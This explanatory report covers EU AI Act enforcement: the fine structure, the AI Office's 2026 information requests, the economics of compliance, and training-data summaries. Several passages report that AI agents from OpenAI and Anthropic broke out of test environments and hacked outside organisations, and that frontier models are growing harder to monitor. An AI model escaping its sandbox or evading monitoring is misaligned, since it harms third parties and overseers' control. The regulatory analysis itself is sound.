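The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for every offence, so a developer can in principle be fined as much for a misleading answer as for failing to assess a model's risks. The article has no lower maximum for failures to provide information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

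For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its turnover. A start-up with turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of it, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

The Commission begins by opening proceedings, which may end in a fine. It can do this straight after asking the company questions, without first evaluating the model or ordering any measures. It then sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the file. Its outside lawyers and technical experts normally see the documents without redactions, while the company gets versions with other people's business secrets removed. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case.

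The Commission generally has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts the period, but the total can't exceed ten years unless court proceedings extend it. For a continuing breach, the five years start only when the breach ends, so a company that should have published a training-data summary in August 2025 and still hasn't can't avoid a fine by waiting five years.

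### The requests of August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. The date comes from Mätzler, a lawyer at Prighter, which represents model providers in their dealings with the Office. Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Some accounts date the news to 1 September, but they refer to the same requests, which the Commission confirmed at its midday press briefing that day, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

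Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that one set of requests dealt with safety and security, mainly for the most advanced models, and the other with copyright and transparency.

The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had contacted developers that hadn't published the training-data summary or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. The Office could identify these companies by the missing summaries or replies, without a technical investigation.

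On safety, Virkkunen confirmed only that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests. The Commission wanted to know:

- how they protect their models, both digitally and physically, against theft by people or by an AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

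It is unclear how many companies received the safety questions. Virkkunen's figure of 30 referred to copyright, but Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) applies it to all the requests. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. This would fit a single mailing to about 30 companies, with an extra section for a few of them.

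Virkkunen said the requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them for months. The requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office, according to an Agence Europe report quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

There is a good case for this approach. A small team has little reason to ask for documents it already holds, and companies have more reason to talk to the Office if talking spares them a formal request. But three months earlier, Christoph had suggested that the Office could ask every signatory of the Code in writing how it was keeping its commitments. That would have exposed gaps before they became accepted practice, and the largest laboratories could have been fined for false answers.

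### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations. On 11 September the Commission said it was still in "close contact" with both companies, but it hadn't said whether either had received a formal request.

In October 2026, Virkkunen confirmed to the German news agency dpa that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that several Chinese companies, which she didn't name, had also received binding requests (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 9 October 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the full Code, so signing it doesn't keep a company from receiving formal questions.

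Virkkunen didn't say when the requests went out. Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI and Anthropic received them in October. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU, the sources said, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. But when Virkkunen described the requests at a summit in Dublin that month, she listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, which are the subjects of the August letters. The companies may have already received the August questions and been named late by the Commission, or the Commission may have reused those questions in October and added some about the breaches.

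Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office had first looked at documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient. If so, the Office followed the approach it had announced before August, trying cooperation first and turning to its powers when that didn't produce enough.

The Commission's August questions concerned general practice. In November it asked both companies for more information. Its spokesperson said the new questions concerned how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the exchange from a report by the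 news site Rapporteur.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission has confirmed only that it has "sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc. It had not opened proceedings under the Act against either company when headlines in October said that the EU was investigating them.

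### Whether the Act covers a failed test

Proceedings over the summer's incidents would face a legal difficulty, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach.

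Judging by Bloomberg's sources, the Commission will probably answer that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the company's offence would be failing in its duty to foresee what its model might do, rather than running the experiment.

Much may depend on whether the company had already released the model it was testing. If it had, the duties under Article 55 already applied, and it would be odd for them to lapse whenever the developer ran an experiment. The exemption is a much better defence if the model was unreleased. Recital 97 gives the Commission some support, because it denies models with systemic risk the exemption for purely internal use. But internal use is different from testing before release, and a recital is a weak basis for a fine.

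A ruling for the companies would leave the Commission with no power to punish a developer for careless testing. That would be a large gap, because a dangerous model can do harm before anyone sells it, as happened to the hacked organisations.

### Staff, experts and informants

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph thinks the AI Office is badly under-resourced for its tasks and that even fewer independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models. He cites a report by Pour Demain, a European think tank, that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain is not neutral, since it campaigns for stricter enforcement, but even half that number would be more than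 double the unit's present staff.

The AI Office's workload is also growing because the Omnibus widened its remit. Officials who are supposed to test models may now have to deal with chatbots too.

The Scientific Panel, a group of experts chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helps the Office. Its members can issue alerts, prompt requests for information and carry out evaluations. The Commission pays them for work the Office requests, and they must be independent of all providers, according to the rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Separately, Cornelißen notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. The Commission has not presented these tests as an evaluation under Article 92.

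The Office also relies on people who know what happens inside companies. It has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for downstream providers, according to Mätzler. An employee can report that a safety test never took place, which 36 officials in Brussels would struggle to discover from the company's documents. If a downstream provider's complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear that provider before closing them.

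### "Fully enforced"

At a press briefing on 11 September, a journalist asked whether the Act gave the Commission any means to respond to the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that "the AI Act is fully enforced". He said the Commission could evaluate models, demand that companies reduce risks and, in extreme cases, recall a model, and that it was high time for the providers to "get their house in order". Cornelißen, who reports the exchange, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

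"Fully enforced" is an exaggeration, because the rules on high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. For general-purpose models, all the powers Regnier listed are in force, but the Commission has so far publicly used only the power to ask questions.

In November, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA wrote an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. Those who joined them included two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Uuk reports that the group wants the Commission to go beyond asking questions and use the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They argue that systemic risk has risen sharply because the latest models have acquired dangerous hacking skills and AI systems have attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents.

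The letter also complains that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about matters such as training compute and test results. This is harder to answer than the call for a faster pace, because a request for information produces another declaration by the company, although a false one carries a fine. Unless an insider comes forward, the Commission can check a developer's claims about its model's abilities only by testing the model, which requires staff.

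The Commission can reasonably defend its pace. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months, and against TikTok, Meta and others later. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he thinks they made platforms that might have treated the rules as a formality take them more seriously. By that standard, proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January would not be late.

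The lack of a fine after four months is therefore weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be. That the Commission has announced no evaluation is stronger evidence, because Article 92 lets it investigate a systemic risk without alleging an offence, and it could have done so after the summer's incidents without accusing either company.

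## How a duty to disclose or a signed code could change a developer's choices

The Commission has not yet fined an AI developer, but the prospect of a fine may already affect what developers do. Customers, courts and employees can also put pressure on a company once they know more about it. A company may also learn something about its own model by writing a risk assessment. Economists and scholars of regulation have studied how these influences work in other industries and why they often fail.

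An incentive is anything that gives a company a reason to choose one course over another, such as a fine for missing documents or a customer who will pay more for a safer model. A legal duty doesn't always come with an incentive. If a developer expects nobody to check its documentation, it has little reason beyond respect for the law to write any.

### Paper, procedure and decision

Incentives can affect a developer at three levels. A change on paper means the developer produces a new document, such as a training-data summary or a safety framework (its written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models). A change of procedure means it works differently, for example by adding a test before each release. A change of decision means it builds, delays or withholds something it otherwise would not have.

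Suppose a developer writes in its safety framework that it will test whether its models can help someone make a biological weapon. So far it has changed only a document. If it then hires biologists and runs the tests, it has changed its procedure. If the results lead it to hold a model back for two months while it improves the safeguards, it has changed a decision.

Reaching one level doesn't guarantee reaching the next, and a company can also skip levels. For example, a developer that drops a collection of pirated books from its training data on its lawyers' advice has changed a decision without publishing anything.

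The most important changes are also the hardest to observe. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a summary on its website, but usually only insiders and inspectors know whether it ran a test. Even the people who took part in a decision may disagree about what the company would have done without the law.

### Telling an effect from a coincidence

A developer that publishes a safety framework a month after signing the Code may have planned to publish it anyway. To credit the Code, one needs some idea of what the developer would have done without it, usually by looking at similar companies that didn't sign.

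Suppose the share of signatories that publish safety test results rises from 30% to 70% in a year, while the share among comparable companies outside the Code rises from 30% to 55%. Something that affected both groups seems to account for 25 points of the signatories' 40-point rise, so the Code can be credited with at most the other 15. Even those 15 are doubtful, because companies chose whether to sign, and those that already planned to publish their results gave up the least by signing.

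This comparison also cannot show the Act's effect, because the Act binds both groups. A better test would compare models that one company released before 2 August 2025 with those it released later, because the older ones have until August 2027 to comply. If the company documents only its newer models, the law is a plausible cause, though companies also tend to pay more attention to their current products. Comparing Europe with other markets can also help. A developer that launches a product in the United States but withholds it from the EU is probably reacting to some European rule, although that rule may be about data protection or competition.

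Timing can rule out some explanations. If a developer first published its framework in 2023, the 2025 Code can't be the reason it exists, though it may be the reason for a later revision. But companies prepare for laws they expect, so a change shortly before a deadline may still be an effect of the law. Two causes can also coincide. The AI Office gained its powers in August 2026, the same summer that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments. If either company tightened its security that autumn, the reason may have been the Office's new powers, fear of another accident, or both.

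California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, so a framework published in 2026 may be as much a response to that law as to the EU AI Act. Developers' own explanations of their choices are useful but not neutral, because a company may prefer to blame regulators for a delay and present a safeguard as its own idea.

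### What a fine is worth to a developer

The simplest reason for a developer to obey the Act is to avoid a fine. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) treats breaking the law as an economic choice, which people make when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money another way. On this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts.

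A company that cares only about expected profit profits from breaking a rule when the amount it saves, G, is greater than p × f, where f is the fine and p is the probability of being fined, or equivalently when p is less than G ÷ f.

A hypothetical developer with worldwide turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. It could breach the Act by leaving out a document that would cost €5 million to prepare, or by skipping a risk assessment that would delay a release and cost €200 million in lost business. The table shows how likely a fine has to be to make each breach unprofitable, first with the maximum fine and then with a tenth of it.

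| Breach | Saving | Break-even chance, fine of €600 million | Break-even chance, fine of €60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a document | €5 million | 0.8% | 8.3% |
| Skipping a release delay | €200 million | 33% | None: the breach pays even if the fine is certain |

Under the maximum fine, leaving out the document pays only if the chance of a fine is below 0.8%, or about one in 120. A developer would have to be very confident of avoiding a fine to leave it out for €5 million. Skipping the delay pays if the chance of a fine is below one in three.

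With the smaller fine, the document is still worth writing if the chance of a fine is at least about one in 12. Delaying isn't worth it even if the fine is certain, because the developer would pay €60 million and keep €140 million. Fines under the same article can therefore give developers a strong reason to produce documents but little reason to hold back a model.

The chance of a fine also differs between the two breaches. For a company to be fined, someone must notice the breach, and the Commission must prove it and decide to impose a fine. Anyone can notice a missing public summary, but a hasty risk assessment is harder to detect and leaves more room for argument about whether it broke the law. If each of the three steps has an even chance, the chance of a fine is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The expected cost of the maximum fine is then €75 million, much less than the €200 million the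 developer saves.

A regulator can make up for a low chance of punishment with a larger fine, since halving the chance and doubling the fine leaves the expected fine unchanged. Becker points out that this saves the state money, because catching offenders takes staff. The Act somewhat resembles this approach, with high maximum fines and 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. But the Commission can't raise a fine past the ceiling, so beyond that point it can increase deterrence only by catching more offenders. Becker also notes that juries may be unwilling to convict when penalties are very severe. The Commission might similarly hesitate to impose a fine of hundreds of millions of euros for a first offence.

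### What the arithmetic leaves out

A fine doesn't cancel the duty. The Commission may still order a developer that left out the €5 million document to write it, in which case the developer has only postponed the expense. This makes the first breach even less attractive than it appears in the table.

The Commission can also restrict a model, which may cost the developer more than a fine. Suppose that skipping the assessment gains the developer €200 million, but that punishment would bring a restriction costing €300 million in profit, on top of the €60 million fine. Skipping it would then be profitable only if the chance of punishment were below 200 ÷ 360, or about 56%. With the fine alone, it would be profitable even if punishment were certain.

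A delay in fining the developer has the opposite effect. If the maximum fine arrives five years after the breach, and the developer can earn 10% a year on its money in the meantime, the €600 million fine costs it about €373 million in today's money. The chance of a fine at which the developer would break even by not delaying its launch rises from 33% to 54%. The people who decide may discount the fine further, because a manager whose bonus depends on an early launch may have left by the time the Commission acts.

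Companies also differ in their attitude to risk. In Becker's analysis, someone who dislikes risk responds more strongly to a percentage increase in the punishment than to the same percentage increase in the chance of it. A cautious board might therefore write the document, and perhaps accept the delay, even when the expected fine alone wouldn't justify doing so.

Finally, the calculation treats the fine as the only consequence of a breach. A dangerous model may also harm the developer's customers and reputation, and many people obey rules because they think they should. Becker's theory accounts for this by including a person's willingness to commit an illegal act among the factors that determine how often they offend, but it doesn't specify how strong that willingness is at an AI company racing its competitors.

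### When outsiders act on what a developer publishes

Published information can put pressure on a company even if the Commission does nothing. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) describe this as an "action cycle" in *Targeting Transparency*. For the cycle to work, people must see the information, understand it and use it in their choices. The company must then notice those choices and respond in a way that serves the law's purpose.

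The training-data summary could set off such a cycle over copyright:

1. A newspaper publisher finds its website in a developer's summary.
2. The publisher demands a licence or goes to court.
3. The developer concludes that using the articles without permission costs more than they are worth.
4. The developer buys a licence or trains its next model without them.

A training-data summary won't lead a developer to stop using a publisher's articles if it is too general for the publisher to recognise its own work, if the publisher can't afford a lawsuit, or if the likely damages are small compared with the value of the data. Even if the likely damages are large, the developer may keep the articles and describe its data more vaguely next time.

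A customer that rents a model, such as a bank, cares about price and the errors its own clients will see. It has much less reason to pay for protection against a stranger using the same model to attack a hospital. Even a bank that cared about such attacks might find it expensive to switch suppliers once it had built its service around one. Investors have a financial stake in preventing harm that could reduce the developer's profits, but not harm the developer will never have to pay for.

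Employees may be more effective at exposing broken commitments. If a company states publicly that it tests every model before release, an engineer who knows it skipped the last test can report a specific false statement. Without the published statement, she would have only a general worry that the company was careless.

Companies sometimes respond to a disclosure duty before outsiders react to what they disclose. Weil and colleagues cite research on American chemical companies that had to disclose their toxic pollution. Some of these companies reduced their pollution before the press and the public had responded. An AI developer could similarly remove an embarrassing source from its training data because a lawyer preparing the training-data summary noticed it and asked for its removal. The absence of lawsuits or lost customers therefore doesn't prove that publication had no effect.

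Disclosure can also draw effort away from whatever a company doesn't have to disclose. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on the subject, gives the example of hospital report cards, which may lead hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, improving the published results but leaving some patients worse off. A developer could likewise train its model to do well on the safety tests whose results it publishes, while neglecting dangers that those tests don't cover.

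Weil and colleagues advise governments to consider tools other than disclosure when there is no agreed measure of a risk or no clear way to communicate it. This suggests that publishing information will do more to protect copyright than to reduce systemic risk. A developer can list the sources of its data, but there is no agreed scale for how much a model would help someone build a weapon. The Act also requires developers to publish much less about systemic risk than about their data.

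Even a well-designed duty to disclose needs regular readers. According to the Transparency Policy Project, where the three scholars present their research, disclosure works only if both users and disclosers make the new information part of their routine decision-making. A summary that journalists read once, in the week it is published, is unlikely to meet that condition. Their book *Full Disclosure* (2009) examines eighteen transparency policies and concludes that such policies are frequently ineffective or counterproductive.

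### What readers infer from silence

Around 1980, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out a version of the argument that a company with good news will disclose it without being legally required to, and that its disclosure will force other companies to disclose too. Economists call this unravelling.

In a simple example, five developers have models with safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Customers know the five scores but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, customers assume every model scores 60, the average. The developer with 100 then gains by publishing. The average of the remaining four falls to 50, so the developer with 80 publishes too. The average then falls to 40, so the developer with 60 publishes, and then to 30, so the developer with 40 publishes. Customers can then work out that the last developer's model scores 20.

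Milgrom (1981) proves a more general version in *Good News and Bad News*, using a salesman and a buyer. The salesman may conceal facts or describe them vaguely, but he can't lie. If the buyer can tell that he is withholding something, she assumes the worst consistent with what he told her, so his best response is to reveal everything relevant. Vague statements don't help him either, since a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may conclude that it barely meets it.

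A duty to disclose would be unnecessary if this always worked, but Dranove and Jin list the assumptions behind the result, and several fail for AI models. Quality has to vary along a single dimension, but one model may resist hackers better than another and give worse medical advice. Sellers have to know the quality of their products, but developers often discover what a model can do months after releasing it. Customers also have to be willing to pay for any improvement, but the bank in the earlier example would not pay to reduce a danger to strangers.

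The cost of publishing can also keep developers silent. Suppose publishing costs each of the five developers as much as 15 points of score are worth. The developers with 100, 80 and 60 still publish, but the developer with 40 would raise its apparent score by only 10 points, so it stays silent, as does the worst developer. Customers can't tell the two apart. A legal duty would help most with the companies at the bottom, which have the least reason to volunteer.

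Customers also have to draw the right conclusion when a developer withholds information. In an experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some players decided whether to reveal private information to others. These senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the withheld information, at least without repeated feedback on how they had done. The senders had predicted this fairly accurately, so withholding was a sensible strategy.

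The hardest condition to meet is probably that the reader can detect withholding. A developer that runs 50 safety tests and publishes 10 looks the same as one that ran only 10. Milgrom also finds that when a buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A developer might do the same when choosing benchmark scores to fill a page.

The Act and the Code can help here by specifying in advance what information developers must record. When every signatory has to keep the same information, the AI Office can see which fields a company has left blank. Milgrom's theory applies to regulators as well as buyers, so the Office could treat each blank as a sign of a problem, as a sceptical buyer would. This doesn't help with information the form leaves out, such as the results of safety tests.

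Silence is harder to interpret for serious incidents, because most developers will have nothing to report most of the time. A regulator that assumed every silent company was hiding an incident would usually be wrong. The AI Office therefore needs another source, such as a whistleblower, to distinguish developers that hide an incident from those that had none.

### Making a company look for risks

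A law can also change a company by making it examine its own operations. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes rules by the stage of a company's work at which they apply. A regulator can require a company to use specific equipment, to achieve specific results, or to identify hazards and plan its own way to control them.

American food-safety rules require a meat processor to examine each stage of production for possible hazards, find the points where it can control them, set a limit at each point and check that it stays within the limit. The processor must also plan what to do when something goes wrong and keep records that inspectors can read. Regulators leave the choice of limits and technologies to the processor. The AI Act similarly requires developers of models with systemic risk to look for the risks and choose many of the safeguards themselves.

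Coglianese and Lazer think the case for this approach is strongest when the government can't easily measure the harm it wants to prevent and companies either differ a lot or have technology that changes quickly. Advanced AI fits both conditions, because developers change their methods every few months and no inspector can measure how much a model has raised the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

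A required security review might change more than a company's paperwork. Suppose the review costs €3 million and has a one in ten chance of finding a serious flaw, which would cost €1 million to repair. The repair would save the company €11 million. Before the review, the expected gain is a tenth of €10 million, or €1 million, so a company that cares only about profit won't pay for the review voluntarily. If the law requires the review, the company has to spend the €3 million anyway. If it then finds the flaw, repairing it is profitable, even if the law sets no penalty for leaving it unrepaired.

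Now suppose the flaw mainly endangers strangers, so that repairing it saves the company only €500,000. The company will find the flaw and leave it alone unless someone makes it act. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms probably won't carry out costly plans unless regulators make them take the public's interests into account. Massachusetts, for instance, required companies to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals but not to follow their plans, and it kept the plans confidential. The AI Act is stricter because Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as assess them, but most of the documents still stay with the AI Office.

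Ordinary documentation may have a similar but smaller effect. When disclosure rules are meant to make managers more aware of what their company does, Coglianese and Lazer consider them a basic form of management-based regulation. A developer that has to record the energy it used in training may calculate it for the first time. Whether the number then affects any decisions depends on who sees it, and if an engineer sends it straight to the legal department, the rule has changed only the company's records.

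The effect on developers' choices may be modest. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that such strategies can bring positive results, but that the results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on these strategies.

### Why a company might keep a voluntary promise

A company that signs a code gives up some freedom, so it needs a reason to sign and another to keep its word. One explanation is that it hopes to avoid something worse. Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for the possibility that the government will intervene if an industry fails to regulate itself. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Heritier and Eckert (2008) examined European environmental policy and asked whether voluntary agreements need this shadow to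 emerge and be effective.

For the threat of legislation to work, companies must believe that the government is able and willing to act, and that a promise will persuade it not to. If the law is coming anyway, there is little point in volunteering. Someone then has to check that companies keep their promises, and the threat has to last, because companies have no further reason to comply if the government loses interest after they sign. Companies may also be tempted to leave the effort to others, since each benefits from its industry's good reputation whether or not it has contributed.

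Unlike most voluntary agreements, the Code is backed by a law already in force, so companies can't forestall regulation by signing it. The value of signing depends on how much more the AI Office demands of companies that don't sign. If Meta, which didn't sign, receives no more questions than Google, which did, other companies may conclude that signing was unnecessary.

The AI Omnibus may also have weakened the threat by postponing the high-risk rules shortly before they were due to apply. A developer could reasonably wonder whether other demanding parts of the Act will be delayed too.

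In their influential book *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should usually begin with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if a company won't cooperate. Severe penalties matter even when the regulator rarely uses them, because they give companies a reason to settle earlier. The Commission's preference for informal dialogue follows this approach closely. This approach depends on developers believing that the Commission will go further if talks fail, which the Commission has yet to show.

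Coglianese and Lazer add a more hopeful reason, also citing Ayres and Braithwaite. Managers are more likely to find rules reasonable when their own company wrote them, so they may follow them more willingly. This applies better to a developer's safety framework than to the Code, which outside experts drafted.

### Compliance for show

The duties could also make things worse. The most familiar danger is box-ticking, where a company writes what the regulator wants to read and otherwise changes nothing. Weil and colleagues list the appearance of compliance as one way companies respond to disclosure laws.

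After the civil rights laws of the 1960s, many American employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that these measures could make an employer look compliant without doing much about discrimination, and that judges came to accept them as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law. Similarly, if officials enforcing the AI Act get used to judging a developer by its safety framework, a well-written framework may protect the company even when its engineers ignore it.

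People often argue that even a document written for show can have consequences. The company may hire people to write it, and some of them will take the work seriously and object when colleagues ignore it. A written promise also gives a whistleblower or inspector something to compare with the company's conduct. This argument is persuasive when someone makes that comparison. If the AI Office only reads documents, it will have difficulty telling careful developers from careless ones that employ good writers.

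### Vaguer promises

Precise promises are easier to enforce, which gives companies a reason to avoid them. A developer might write that it will not release a model that scores above 40% on a particular hacking test. If the next model scores 45%, releasing it would clearly break the promise. A developer that promises "appropriate safeguards for advanced capabilities" can release the same model and argue that its safeguards were appropriate. Before regulators took an interest, a precise promise carried little more risk for the company than a vague one, since the company could revise it whenever it became inconvenient.

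For the same reason, the loss may be smaller than it looks. A strict threshold offers little protection if the company would drop it under commercial pressure. A more modest promise that the company expects to keep could be worth more. The regulator can also insist on specifics or, like Milgrom's buyer, treat vagueness as a bad sign. But the AI Office has to be willing to reject a vague document from a large developer, because if it accepts one, other developers will see how little they need to write.

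### Less candid records

An employee who thinks a model is dangerous may hesitate to say so in writing if the Commission can later demand the document. Company lawyers may add to this hesitation by asking staff to raise concerns in meetings or to use milder words. This makes it harder for the company itself to notice problems, because a manager who reads only cautious reports won't learn how worried the engineers are.

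A developer might even avoid learning what it would have to disclose. Dranove and Jin review theoretical work showing that when companies must pay to learn about their products, compulsory disclosure can lead them to gather less information. Their example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings. An AI developer could similarly avoid testing for an ability it suspects a model has.

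The Act makes it harder for developers of models with systemic risk to avoid finding problems by not testing, because they have a duty to evaluate those models. Good records can also help a company show that it took reasonable care, and the confidentiality rules keep those records from competitors. Developers still have an incentive to test only where bad results are unlikely. This also makes their own reports harder to interpret, since a fall in recorded problems could mean that their models have become safer or that their staff have become more careful about what they write down.

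## Summaries of training data before and after enforcement began

Training-data summaries are public, so outsiders can check whether developers have published them. Researchers who searched in January 2026, five months after the duty began, found no summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By the first week of August, when fines became possible, all six had published at least one. The prospect of fines is the obvious explanation, but several other things also changed during those months.

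### The template

A provider must publish the summary by the day it puts the model on the EU market, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If it keeps training the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the mandatory form, which has three sections.

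In the first section, the provider identifies itself and the model, gives the date of its newest training data and describes the languages covered. For each type of data it also ticks one of three size bands:

| Type of data | Smallest band | Middle band | Largest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
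| Audio or video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

These bands are very wide, and the top one for text no longer separates large models from small ones. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro was in the same text band as SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion parameters.

The second section covers where the data came from. How much a provider has to reveal depends on the source:

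| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link if there is one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it used any, and of what type |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the provider scraped | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains |
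| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products |
| Data generated by AI | The names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. A developer that draws equally on 20 public text collections must name them all, since each makes up 5%, but one that draws equally on 40 doesn't have to name any, since each makes up only 2.5%. Providers may not split up a collection to get under the threshold.

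For scraped pages, the provider ranks domains by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%. A company that scraped three million domains would have to list 300,000. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

*A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), by the digital-policy group Open Future, criticises the wording of this rule. The group, which had proposed a stricter template, wanted separate lists for text, images and video. The Commission instead requires one ranking that is "representative" of all of them, but does not explain how to compare a gigabyte of video with a gigabyte of text. If a provider ranks sites by file size, a few video platforms could push most newspapers off the list. A measure that favours text could leave out the picture libraries used to train the model to generate images.

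In the third section, the provider describes how it respected opt-outs from data mining and kept illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse, out of the training data.

Providers don't have to disclose individual works, the proportions of each source, or the details of how they curated the data. The European Commission left these out to protect trade secrets. It requires least about licensed data because the rights holders already know about the deal. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), policymakers want such disclosures to work like nutrition labels. But the summary doesn't show how much of the data was licensed, so a developer that licensed one small archive ticks the same box as one that licensed almost all its data.

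### What a newspaper can learn about GPT-5.5

EU copyright law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. A regional newspaper that has reserved the right for its articles would want to know whether OpenAI's crawler visited its site afterward, and whether the articles were used to train a model.

OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.5. According to the summary, as reported by Maynard, OpenAI used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, as well as images, audio and video. The summary lists publicly available datasets among the sources, along with data from users of OpenAI products such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex.

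AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires a list. A website owner therefore can't learn from the summaries whether OpenAI scraped its site. Similarly, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summaries name no scraped domains.

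Even a complete list of scraped sites could leave out the domains in Common Crawl, because the template counts it as a public dataset. Many developers use Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. The newspaper could search it for its articles if it knew which edition the developer had used, but the AI Accountability Lab found that most providers leave this out. Some, including Mistral, also omit the names of their crawlers, which the newspaper would need to find their visits in its server logs or block them in future.

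The Commission recommends that providers answer rights holders who ask about unlisted sites, but providers may refuse. The AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, not whether it used a particular article. If a newspaper goes to court, it has to prove both that the developer used its work and that this infringed its rights, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains. If its domain were named, the newspaper could at least judge whether a lawsuit was worth considering, which also gives developers a good reason to leave the names out.

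Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that longer lists wouldn't help much because they show what a developer collected but not why. For instance, no summary describes how a crawler chooses which pages to visit first, a choice that can favour older, English-language sites. This is a fair objection for people who study bias, but it matters less to the newspaper, which mainly wants to know whether its articles are in the training data.

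### The copyright policy

The Code's copyright chapter partly specifies how to meet the Act's separate duty to have a copyright policy. Signatories commit to writing and following such a policy, and to crawling only material they can lawfully access, which rules out bypassing paywalls. They also commit to respecting machine-readable opt-outs such as robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may not copy from a website. The remaining commitments are to reduce the risk that models reproduce protected works and to give rights holders a contact for complaints.

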